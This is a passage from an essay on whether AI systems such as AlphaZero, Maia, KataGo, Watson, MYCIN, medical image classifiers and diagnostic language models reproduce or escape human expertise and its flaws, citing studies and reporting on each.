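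### AlphaZero: a closer match

AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, comes closer to the human method. It started with the rules of chess and no other chess knowledge. Its central part is a neural network that takes in a position, suggests moves by giving each possible move a probability, and estimates how the game will end as a single number.

The network guides a search. Each simulated line of play starts from the current position and continues until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The program favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions, and that it has rarely tried in earlier simulations. The network then evaluates the new position, and the program includes this value in the running average for each move that led there. After many simulations, the program generally plays the move it has tried most often.

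AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, starting with a random network that made random moves. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its estimates came closer to the actual result and its suggestions came closer to the moves the search had favored. The network thus learned to immediately suggest moves that the search had needed hundreds of simulations to find. Some theories of human skill that Bilalić and colleagues review similarly describe practice as a shift from working out an answer to retrieving it from memory.

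AlphaZero's training took nine hours on thousands of specialised processors. Silver and colleagues then matched it against Stockfish, a traditional champion program, over 1,000 games. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, although it examined only 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which meant examining about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's.

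Silver and colleagues call this selective search "arguably a more humanlike approach". In their comparison, a grandmaster examines hundreds of positions per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best traditional engines tens of millions. AlphaZero therefore still examines about a hundred times as many positions as a grandmaster, but like a person, it uses fast recognition to propose moves and search to check them.

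It is harder to tell whether the recognition itself is alike. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated this by looking inside the network for concepts that people use to describe positions, such as king safety, mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and the threat of checkmate. For each concept, they fed the network up to 100,000 positions from human games, recorded each layer's activity, and fitted a weighted sum of that activity to the concept's value. They then tested the weighted sum on new positions. If it predicted the value well, that layer held information about the concept in an easily readable form.

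The weighted sum predicted many concepts well, including some complicated ones. Once the network had been learning for a while, the weighted sum accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score of a position from the tenth layer on. Before training, it could hardly predict this score. Early in training, the network's estimates of who would win depended mostly on the count of pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, never showed up clearly.

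AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it cannot have copied these concepts from people. The most likely explanation is that noticing them helps any player win, which supports the idea that the program reproduced part of the human strength. However, McGrath and colleagues caution that their method finds only correlations. The network may compute something else that is correlated with king safety, or it may hold information about king safety without using it to choose a move.

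### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero may have some concepts that people lack, even if it shares many with them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for such concepts by looking for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it contained something absent from human games and another program could learn it from examples.

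They then presented the surviving concepts as puzzles to four of the world's best players, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The players first solved a set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four players' scores rose, from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%.

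These percentages come from 12 to 16 puzzles per player at each stage, so the smallest gain is a single puzzle. The study had no control group, and the last set may have been easier than the first. Still, the players' comments suggest they understood the plans. In one puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn in front of its own king to open lines on that side of the board. One grandmaster called this "not natural" while explaining why it worked.

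Grandmasters could presumably not have learned much from a player whose strength came only from calculating millions of positions, so some of what AlphaZero's network contains is close enough to human chess thinking for a person to adopt.

Schut and colleagues also suggest that the remaining difference comes from how people are taught chess. Beginners learn rules such as controlling the centre, developing the pieces and getting the king to safety, and these rules influence which ideas they consider later. AlphaZero learned without them and seems to sacrifice pieces or switch from one side of the board to the other more readily. In the final puzzles, the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, perhaps because they fell back on strategies they knew better. This looks much like the Einstellung effect, although the study did not test for it.

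Other differences have less to do with recognition. People have limited energy and time, so they often simplify a winning position or choose a safer move over the best one. AlphaZero was under no pressure to finish quickly, because its training did not reward quick wins. Here the machine lacks a human weakness mainly because it has more computing power.

### Maia: copying the players, mistakes included

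*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program that uses a network like AlphaZero's but learns from human games instead of self-play. It is trained to predict the move a person will make, good or bad. Its designers left out the tree search because it made the predictions worse.

The original Maia was a set of nine networks, each for players of a different strength, from a rating of 1100 (fairly weak) to 1900 (strong amateur). Each learned from about 12 million games on the website Lichess. Maia did worst when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated ones, but it was still right 46% of the time, which equals the best that Stockfish or a program like AlphaZero did at any level. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that covers all levels.

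Maia reproduces human flaws only in part, though it learned from human games and should reproduce them if any program does. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the network for players rated about 1100 reached a rating of 1487 in fast games on Lichess. By the standard formula for chess ratings, it should score about 90% against the players it learned from. Ratings for different kinds of game are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

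Goldberg's result suggests an explanation. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move and the other 60% make a variety of mistakes, with no single mistake made by more than 20% of players. Maia plays the most likely move, so it gets this position right every time. But if 60% of players fall for the same trap, Maia always plays the losing move too. Choosing the most likely human move removes people's scattered errors (noise) but keeps the ones most of them share (bias).

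So Maia is better evidence than Deep Blue for separating a skill from noise, because its skill comes from people. But it may not work the way they do. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia predicts human moves without explicitly modeling the thinking behind them. Several processes could produce the same predictions.

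### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Evidence from Go suggests that chess engines may still have serious flaws despite their strength. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

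The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs.

The attacker exploits one weakness in KataGo. A Go player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker steers KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and drops sharply only just before the capture, often by a single move, when it is too late to save the stones.

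People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The expert also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

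KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring-shaped positions. The original attack stopped working, but the attacker began to win again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and a version they had hardened through nine rounds of attack and defence. The table gives the success of a new attack on each version. The last column gives the amount of search KataGo used, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64.

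| Version of KataGo | Defence | Games won by a new attacker | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| May 2023 | Training on ring-shaped positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | More of the same training | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | Positions from two newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| Researchers' own version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |

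The defences helped somewhat. The attacker's 81% win rate against the hardened version fell when that version searched more, though another attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. The December 2023 version also had a second, unrelated weakness. It gave away two stones for nothing and then lost a large part of the board. Tseng and colleagues tested no networks later than May 2024, and heavier training of the same kind may have helped since then.

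They also replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a quite different type, and the ring attack still worked. That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never encounter the odd positions that would expose its mistake. If so, the training method that kept AlphaZero free of human habits also gave KataGo a weakness that people do not have. Tseng and colleagues note that amateurs easily learn to understand ring-shaped groups, and that it is easy to teach a novice to defend against the attack.

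The weakness is a bias, and it looks like a case of the overconfidence in software that Kahneman mentioned. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so chess programs may not have an equally bad weakness. But the Go programs' long record of beating the best human players did not reveal this one, and a similar record in chess does not rule one out.

### How far this supports separation

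AlphaZero is the best chess evidence for the premise that capability can be separated from human flaws. It combines recognition with search, seems to share many human concepts, and has no fatigue or fear of running out of time. But those two flaws come from having a body and limited time, so their absence is weak evidence that recognition can exist without the errors that recognition itself causes.

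A researcher could test this directly with the Einstellung effect, by giving AlphaZero's network the positions from Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, in which the familiar move and the better one differ from the start. The network would be tested first without search and then with it. If it ranked the better move higher without search, that would be good evidence that a machine can have the recognition without the flaw. If it ranked the familiar move higher and search corrected the error, the flaw would still be part of the recognition, and the machine would be avoiding its effects by checking more alternatives.

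The second outcome would be unsurprising, because AlphaZero's search has a rule that returns it to moves it has explored little. A player whose eyes keep drifting back to the smothered mate has no such rule. KataGo's search also has one, but it doesn't reliably prevent the ring attack, because returning to a little-explored move helps only if the network correctly rates the resulting position as good.

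## Quiz answering: how Watson won and what happened when it left the quiz

Clues on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* can be about ballet, embroidery or American diplomacy, and many contain puns. A machine that wins there therefore seems closer to general capability than Deep Blue or AlphaZero, since a chess program needs to know only about chess. After Watson won, IBM tried to turn it into an adviser on cancer treatment, which tests the extension premise more directly than anything a chess program has done.

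### The match

*Jeopardy!* rewards speed and judgement as well as knowledge, as Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain in *Building Watson*. Three contestants face a board of 30 clues in six categories, and the harder clues are worth more money. One player picks a clue and the host reads it aloud. A light then shows that the buzzers are live, and anyone who pressed too early has to wait half a second before trying again. The first player to buzz answers. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance to answer. A few clues are Daily Doubles, which only the player who picked them can answer, after betting part of their score. The game ends with Final Jeopardy, a single clue on which everyone bets in secret and writes down an answer.

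In January 2011 Watson played two games against Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, another of the show's greatest champions. *Machines beat us at our own game* (Borenstein and Robertson, 2011) gives the final totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Watson had no access to the web during play. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound, or that needed a spoken explanation from the host.

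Two games are a small sample, but *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) reports a longer record from practice games in a replica of the studio. Watson won 64% of 73 games against typical contestants and then, after many improvements, 71% of 55 games against strong tournament players. With three players in each game, an evenly matched contestant would win about a third of the time. So Watson was clearly better than the tournament players, although they still beat it fairly often.

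It is less clear that Watson was better at answering questions. The table's human figures are Tesauro and colleagues' estimates from about 3,000 broadcast games, and Watson's come from IBM's own tests in 2010. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all clues that a player would answer correctly if nobody else could buzz in.

| Player | Clues attempted | Right when attempted | Right out of all clues |
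|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestants | 61% | 87% | 53% |
| The 100 best players | 80% | 89% | 71% |
| The ten best players | 86% | 92% | 78% |
| Watson in 2010 | 70% | 85% | 60% |

Watson improved before the match, so the gap had probably narrowed by then. It also had a large advantage on the buzzer. Tesauro and colleagues estimate that when both opponents also tried to buzz, Watson buzzed first about 70% of the time against the very best players and 80% against average ones. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011) remarked that no one needs another demonstration that computers react faster than people. Betting and choosing clues well also mattered. In IBM's simulations, Watson won 70% of games with its full set of strategies and 50% with simple rules of thumb.

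### From a clue to an answer

Ferrucci and colleagues use the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" to illustrate part of Watson's method. The answer is Nixon.

Watson began by analysing the grammar of the clue. It looked for the word that the answer should replace, here "He", and for any word that showed what type of answer was needed. It also looked for relations between things, such as one person pardoning another. If a clue seemed to contain two smaller clues, Watson tried solving them separately.

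It then searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works for possible answers. It collected several hundred candidates, even though most were wrong, because it could not add the right answer later if it missed it here. A quick check, such as whether a candidate was the right type of thing, cut the list to about a hundred.

For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again with the candidate added to the words of the clue. One passage it found was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." More than 50 scoring methods then rated how well such evidence supported each candidate. One method counted the important words that the passage shared with the clue, and another looked for similar sequences of words. Both gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, since the two names are in the same sentence. A third method, which compared the grammatical structure of the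 passage and the clue, gave Nixon a higher score because the clue is about the person who received the pardon.

Different methods settled other clues. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date check eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search ranked Bolivia above Argentina because news reports often mention a border dispute between Chile and Bolivia. Geographical evidence and more reliable sources moved Argentina ahead.

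Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined all the scores into a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer was right. It had learned how to weight each score from old clues with known answers, which made it more like a formula fitted to true outcomes than one fitted to an expert's judgements. As with the formulas, people supplied the cues. About 20 researchers wrote and tested the scoring methods, running more than 5,500 experiments in three years. Answering a clue took two hours on one processor, and IBM cut this to a few seconds by spreading the work over about 2,500 processors.

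### When to buzz

Watson's usual rule was to buzz when its confidence was above about one half. If the confidence is c and the clue is worth D dollars, the expected change in score from answering is

c × D − (1 − c) × D = (2c − 1) × D,

which is positive when c is more than ½.

This ignores the opponents, who may score if the player stays silent. Suppose a right answer raises the player's chance of winning the game by G, and staying silent changes it by N, which is negative. A wrong answer costs about G and also gives the opponents their chance to score, so its total effect is N − G. Buzzing is better than silence when

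c × G + (1 − c) × (N − G) > N, or c > G / (2G − N).

For a $1,000 clue early in a game, Tesauro and colleagues estimate G at 3.25 percentage points and N at about −0.96. The threshold is then 3.25 / 7.46 ≈ 0.44, so buzzing is worthwhile even when the answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Former contestants who played practice games against Watson thought even 50% was too low, and some objected loudly. IBM kept the 50% rule for most of the game, partly because Watson was slightly overconfident around that level and partly because its wrong answers often revealed the right one.

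The score can matter far more near the end of a game. A player who enters Final Jeopardy with more than twice anyone else's total cannot lose, so small differences around such boundaries matter a great deal. Tesauro and colleagues analysed one situation with a $2,000 clue left and opponents on 13,000 and 6,600. Watson's threshold was 0.12 if its own score was just below 13,000 and 0.65 if it was just above. In one practice game the threshold fell to zero, because a wrong answer would leave Watson no worse off than staying silent.

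### Missing weaknesses and strange mistakes

Contestants rarely have time to do this arithmetic. In another practice game, a champion with 12,800 points buzzed on the last clue before Final Jeopardy, when Watson had 23,200. A right answer would not have improved his chances, and his wrong answer made it impossible for him to win. Watson's program would never have buzzed in that position. People also bet too little. On the last Daily Double of a game, they bet $2,870 on average, while the best bet averaged $6,220. Tesauro and colleagues suggest that players may underestimate how often they will be right, or may be too averse to risk.

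Watson kept everything it had stored but could fail to find it. Its designers aimed to have the right answer among the first 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. For the rest, Watson was much like a contestant who has read the answer but cannot recall it. Unlike language models, which sometimes invent answers, Watson mostly took its candidates from existing texts and databases, though it could still pick the wrong one.

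Watson's best-known mistake came in Final Jeopardy of the first game. The category was US cities, and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle in that war. Jennings and Rutter both correctly wrote Chicago, while Watson wrote "What is Toronto?????"

The New Atlantis (2011) points out that nothing in the wording of the clue is strongly associated with Chicago, so searching for its words would not help much. Watson's failure to rule out a Canadian city is more puzzling. Only the category mentions the United States, and Ferrucci and colleagues had found that categories are sometimes essential to understanding a clue and sometimes misleading. Darwinian Conservatism (2015), a blog, adds that some small American towns are called Toronto and that the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League.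 Eric Nyberg, a computer scientist who worked on Watson, told the Associated Press that a person would have considered Toronto and discarded it, but that Watson did not have that kind of comparative knowledge.

However, Watson's confidence in Toronto was only 14%, against 11% for Chicago. It would not have buzzed in on an ordinary clue, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer. Watson made a mistake that people would not make, though it was not overconfident. KataGo's mistake with ring-shaped groups was worse in this respect, because the program put its chance of winning at almost 100%.

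Watson's best support for the separation premise is its good calibration, meaning that its confidence closely matched how often it was right. But this calibration was added to a process quite unlike a contestant's. Contestants often buzz only when they already know the answer, whereas Watson tested a hundred candidates against stored text. Some categories also suited that process for reasons that had little to do with human skill. *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (Lieberman, 2011) notes that in a category about people in Beatles songs, matching the lyrics was enough to get most of the way to an answer. Watson mainly replaced the human strength with a different process, as Deep Blue had done in chess.

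### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle argued that Watson did not understand the questions, its own answers or the fact that it had won. Warthen quotes Searle's article at length in *Just FYI*. Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that are answers. Even if his answers became indistinguishable from a native speaker's, he would not understand a word of Chinese. A computer has only symbols and rules for manipulating them, so Searle concludes that it does not understand anything either. Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) raised a similar objection in *Watson Still Can't Think*.

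Searle may be right about understanding, but the argument is about capability. If someone without understanding can give answers as good as a native speaker's, as in his example, then a lack of understanding does not by itself limit what a system can do. His objection counts against the claim that Watson had the human strength, if that strength includes understanding the clue. This is another reason to regard Watson as a case of replacement.

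A lack of understanding would matter for capability if it made a real system fail when the task changed. Watson's Toronto answer suggests that it might, and giving the system a different task would test this.

IBM ran a small test of this kind in 2008, before the match, using questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, an annual evaluation of search systems. These questions were worded much more simply than *Jeopardy!* clues, but the program got only about 35% of them right, compared with more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues at the time. IBM's researchers spent a few weeks adding components built for the new questions and retrained the weights, and accuracy on those questions rose above 60%. When they repeated the experiment in 2010, accuracy rose from 51% to 67%. These results support the extension premise to some extent, because the general design was clearly reusable. But engineers had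 to adapt it, and the new task was still to find short factual answers in text.

### From the quiz to cancer treatment

The move to medicine was a much larger change. In 2011 the Associated Press reported hopes that a program like Watson would scan the medical literature and suggest likely diagnoses for a doctor to check. IBM later focused on cancer treatment and promised more. In 2017 the news site STAT investigated the results in an article that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. It quotes an IBM sales representative saying the system could find "even new approaches" to cancer care.

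IBM had two main projects, both with cancer hospitals. It developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and sold it to hospitals around the world. It also worked with MD Anderson in Houston on a separate adviser for that hospital.

Both needed a program that could read medical records, which are full of abbreviations, shorthand and errors. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, told STAT that this was much harder than anyone had expected. In Strickland (2019), *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio says that AI systems missed subtle clues in medical text that a doctor would notice. That was a limit of language technology at the time, and later language models read such text far better.

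The source of the right answers also had to change. Watson had learned its weights for the quiz from thousands of clues with agreed answers, but cancer treatment has no such set. Doctors often disagree about treatment, especially after a first one fails. Watson for Oncology therefore took its recommendations from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. It still searched the medical literature, but only for studies to accompany the recommendation.

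STAT's reporters watched three of the doctors prepare the system to advise on bladder cancer. The doctors had to decide what the system should recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, although the surgeon in the group said this seldom cured such patients. The doctors had to choose which options to mark as recommended, even where they had no good trial to rely on.

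Watson, which had won the quiz by learning from correct answers, now reproduced the preferences of particular experts, much as Goldberg's formulas did. Doctors abroad complained that the advice favoured American patients and methods of care. Andrew Seidman, a lead trainer at the hospital, called it "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience is the next best thing to evidence from randomised trials. That is a reasonable defence of giving the advice to hospitals with few specialists, some of which said it saved time. The defence does not support the separation premise, because the system had the experts' bias by design.

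Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. The rate was as high as 96% for some cancers in some countries, but only about 33% in an unpublished Danish study, and the Danish hospital decided not to buy the system. Agreement rates don't show whether the advice was good, since a system that always agreed with the doctors would add nothing, and when it disagreed, its advice could be better or worse than theirs.

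In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM slides from the previous year that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal haemorrhage for a patient who was already bleeding severely (Nextgov, *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments*, 2018). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed the errors to training on a few invented cases instead of real patients. STAT found no deaths resulting from the advice, according to Healthcare Dive.

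The MD Anderson project had stopped by then. A University of Texas audit found that the project had cost $62.1 million and that the hospital had skirted contracting rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). IBM sold much of its health business to an investment firm in 2022.

### Technical and commercial causes

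Some of these failures are weak evidence of what machines can do. The Texas audit was about contracts, and a badly managed project can fail even if its technology is sound. IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 consecutive quarters when STAT investigated, and STAT's interviews suggested that the company had rushed the product out. Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall* reports that IBM also spent about $4 billion on health data companies, which then shrank under its ownership. Training on invented cases and selling the system without clinical trials were also choices. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, defended the lack of trials by saying that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes, but a treatment adviser's benefit is not obvious in the way a parachute's is.

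More patience and better management would not have given Watson an answer key for cancer treatment. A quiz player learns the one accepted answer to a clue within seconds, but the result of a cancer treatment may take years to appear, and nobody sees what another treatment would have done for the same patient. Chin said that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which groups respond to which drugs, and that no network of hospitals was supplying Watson with enough data. The system was also slow to update. After nearly six years of work, it covered seven types of cancer, and new research could change the guidelines for one of them within a week.

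Watson's failure at medical work is evidence against a simple version of the extension premise, in which engineers can take a machine's strength at one task and apply it to the next. Watson's search methods could be reused, but its accuracy and calibration depended on a large stock of questions with known answers. The failure doesn't show that machines cannot do such work. Other programs have outscored doctors at diagnosis, where a later test can often supply the right answer.

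## Diagnosis: machines that outscore doctors, and the errors they share with them

Later tests can often confirm a diagnosis, so researchers can give doctors and machines the same cases and count how many each got right. Psychologists and doctors have also studied the errors doctors typically make in diagnosis, so researchers can check whether machines make them too.

One of these errors is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first information received. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* gives the example of a patient with a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, whose symptoms first look like a heart attack. A doctor who has settled on a heart attack may fail to use later findings that point to the tear. A related error is premature closure, or accepting a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. But *Distinguishing anchoring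 from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* notes that anchoring can help doctors when they start from a well-founded figure for how common a disease is.

Doctors also get tired, and they disagree with one another. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) measured the disagreement. Five infectious disease specialists at Stanford University and a computer program, MYCIN, chose drugs for ten patients with meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain. Eight specialists from elsewhere rated the choices without knowing that some came from a program. On average, they found only 55.5% of the Stanford specialists' choices acceptable. For one patient, four of the raters would have given penicillin alone, while the other four would have added a second drug.

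### MYCIN: rules from specialists

Researchers at Stanford developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. They wrote its rules mainly from specialists' knowledge. Shortliffe (1976) gives examples of the original 200 rules in *Details of the Consultation System*. Under one rule, if an unidentified bacterium is rod-shaped, grows in air and is "gram-negative" in a standard staining test, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria.

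MYCIN worked backwards from its goal of choosing a drug. This required identifying the likely organism, so the program searched for rules that could identify it, and then for the facts those rules required. If it could not work out a fact from other rules, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). For evidence that supports a conclusion, the factor was originally defined as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

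(probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before).

A finding that raises the probability of a disease from 50% to 75% therefore has a factor of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors a and b, MYCIN combined them as

a + b × (1 − a).

Two findings with a certainty factor of 0.5 each have a combined factor of 0.75, which would mean a probability of 87.5%. But if the findings are independent, both in people with the disease and in people without it, probability theory gives 90%, because each finding triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1 and then to 9:1. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that the original definition of the factors is inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them.

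This does not seem to have hurt MYCIN much. Yu and colleagues gave it the same written summaries of the ten patients as the Stanford doctors. The doctors could use textbooks and take as long as they liked, but could not examine the patients. The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists. The figures were 57.5% for the treatment the patients had received, 45% for a doctor still in training and 30% for a medical student.

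MYCIN barely outscored the best specialist, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80 to the specialist's 50. More impressively, MYCIN's drugs would have covered the true cause in all ten cases. Two of the five specialists, and three of the less senior participants, gave no effective treatment to a patient whose meningitis came from tuberculosis. One subtle clue was that the patient had had headaches and other symptoms for a week before coming to hospital.

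Yu and colleagues explain that doctors have to think of a disease to recognise it, whereas a rare disease remained available to MYCIN once someone had entered it. This supports the separation premise fairly well where the flaw is a capacity limit, because much of MYCIN's knowledge came from specialists who had that limit. It is weaker evidence about bias, because MYCIN, like Goldberg's formulas, would have reproduced its specialists' false beliefs.

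### Image classifiers: learning from the wrong part of the picture

An image classifier learns from examples rather than from rules written by specialists. It is usually a neural network trained on a large set of images with known answers, such as chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network estimates the probability of pneumonia in each X-ray, and training then slightly adjusts its internal weights to move that estimate closer to the label. After many rounds the network may be very accurate, although nobody has told it which parts of an image matter.

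But it can also learn from parts that don't matter. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from another. A network could therefore score well by recognising where an X-ray came from, and the researchers found that networks could identify the source almost perfectly. The clues included the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. In three of five comparisons, the pneumonia networks did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data.

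No radiologist would mistake a metal marker for a sign of pneumonia. Like KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups, this flaw did not come from people, and testing the machine on more X-rays from the same hospitals would not reveal it.

The best evidence about classifiers in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray) without AI. In the other group, a classifier gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The classifier also marked suspicious areas for them.

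Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed at screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI support also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that AI support was not appreciably worse, but the difference could easily be chance. The figures also imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which suggests that most of the extra cancers would not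 have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have done any harm.

MASAI compared radiologists who had a machine with radiologists who did not, so it does not show that machines outperform doctors. The combination may work well because radiologists and machines miss different cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers, which screening had not caught. A classifier had marked the right place in 16 of them and the wrong place in 11.

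### Language models on difficult written cases

Large language models now get the highest scores in diagnosis. Most of the models in these studies are general-purpose rather than built for medicine, so their results bear on more than narrow systems.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, builds its test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A second language model has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or model asks for. If a test is not in the file, the second model makes up a plausible result, because a missing result would reveal that the test was the wrong one to order. A third model grades the final diagnosis.

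Microsoft also built a system called MAI-DxO, in which a single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for mistakes. The table shows the results, with MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 general doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
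| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels together | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors had a median of 12 years' experience and attempted only the 56 most recent cases. The AI systems did at least as well on those cases as on the older ones, and most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so they had probably not memorised the answers.

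The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other outside help, partly because the cases are available online. In ordinary practice they could have looked things up, asked a colleague or referred the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues concede that nobody could expect one doctor to master such a range of cases, and ask whether a hospital team would be a better comparison. The models' advantage probably comes in large part from the amount of information they store. As with MYCIN, this is evidence that a machine can escape a limit on human capacity, but it does not show whether the machine reasons with less bias.

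The gap may also be smaller than the 2025 figures suggest. A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in October 2026, but International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) emphasizes that it was still a controlled simulation. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports a score of 83% for MAI-DxO. Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general doctors, compared with four times in the earlier version of the study.

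In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and two experienced doctors on the records of 76 real cases from a Boston hospital's emergency department. At three points in each case, the model and the doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without being told who had written them, and they could almost never tell. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

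| Moment | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

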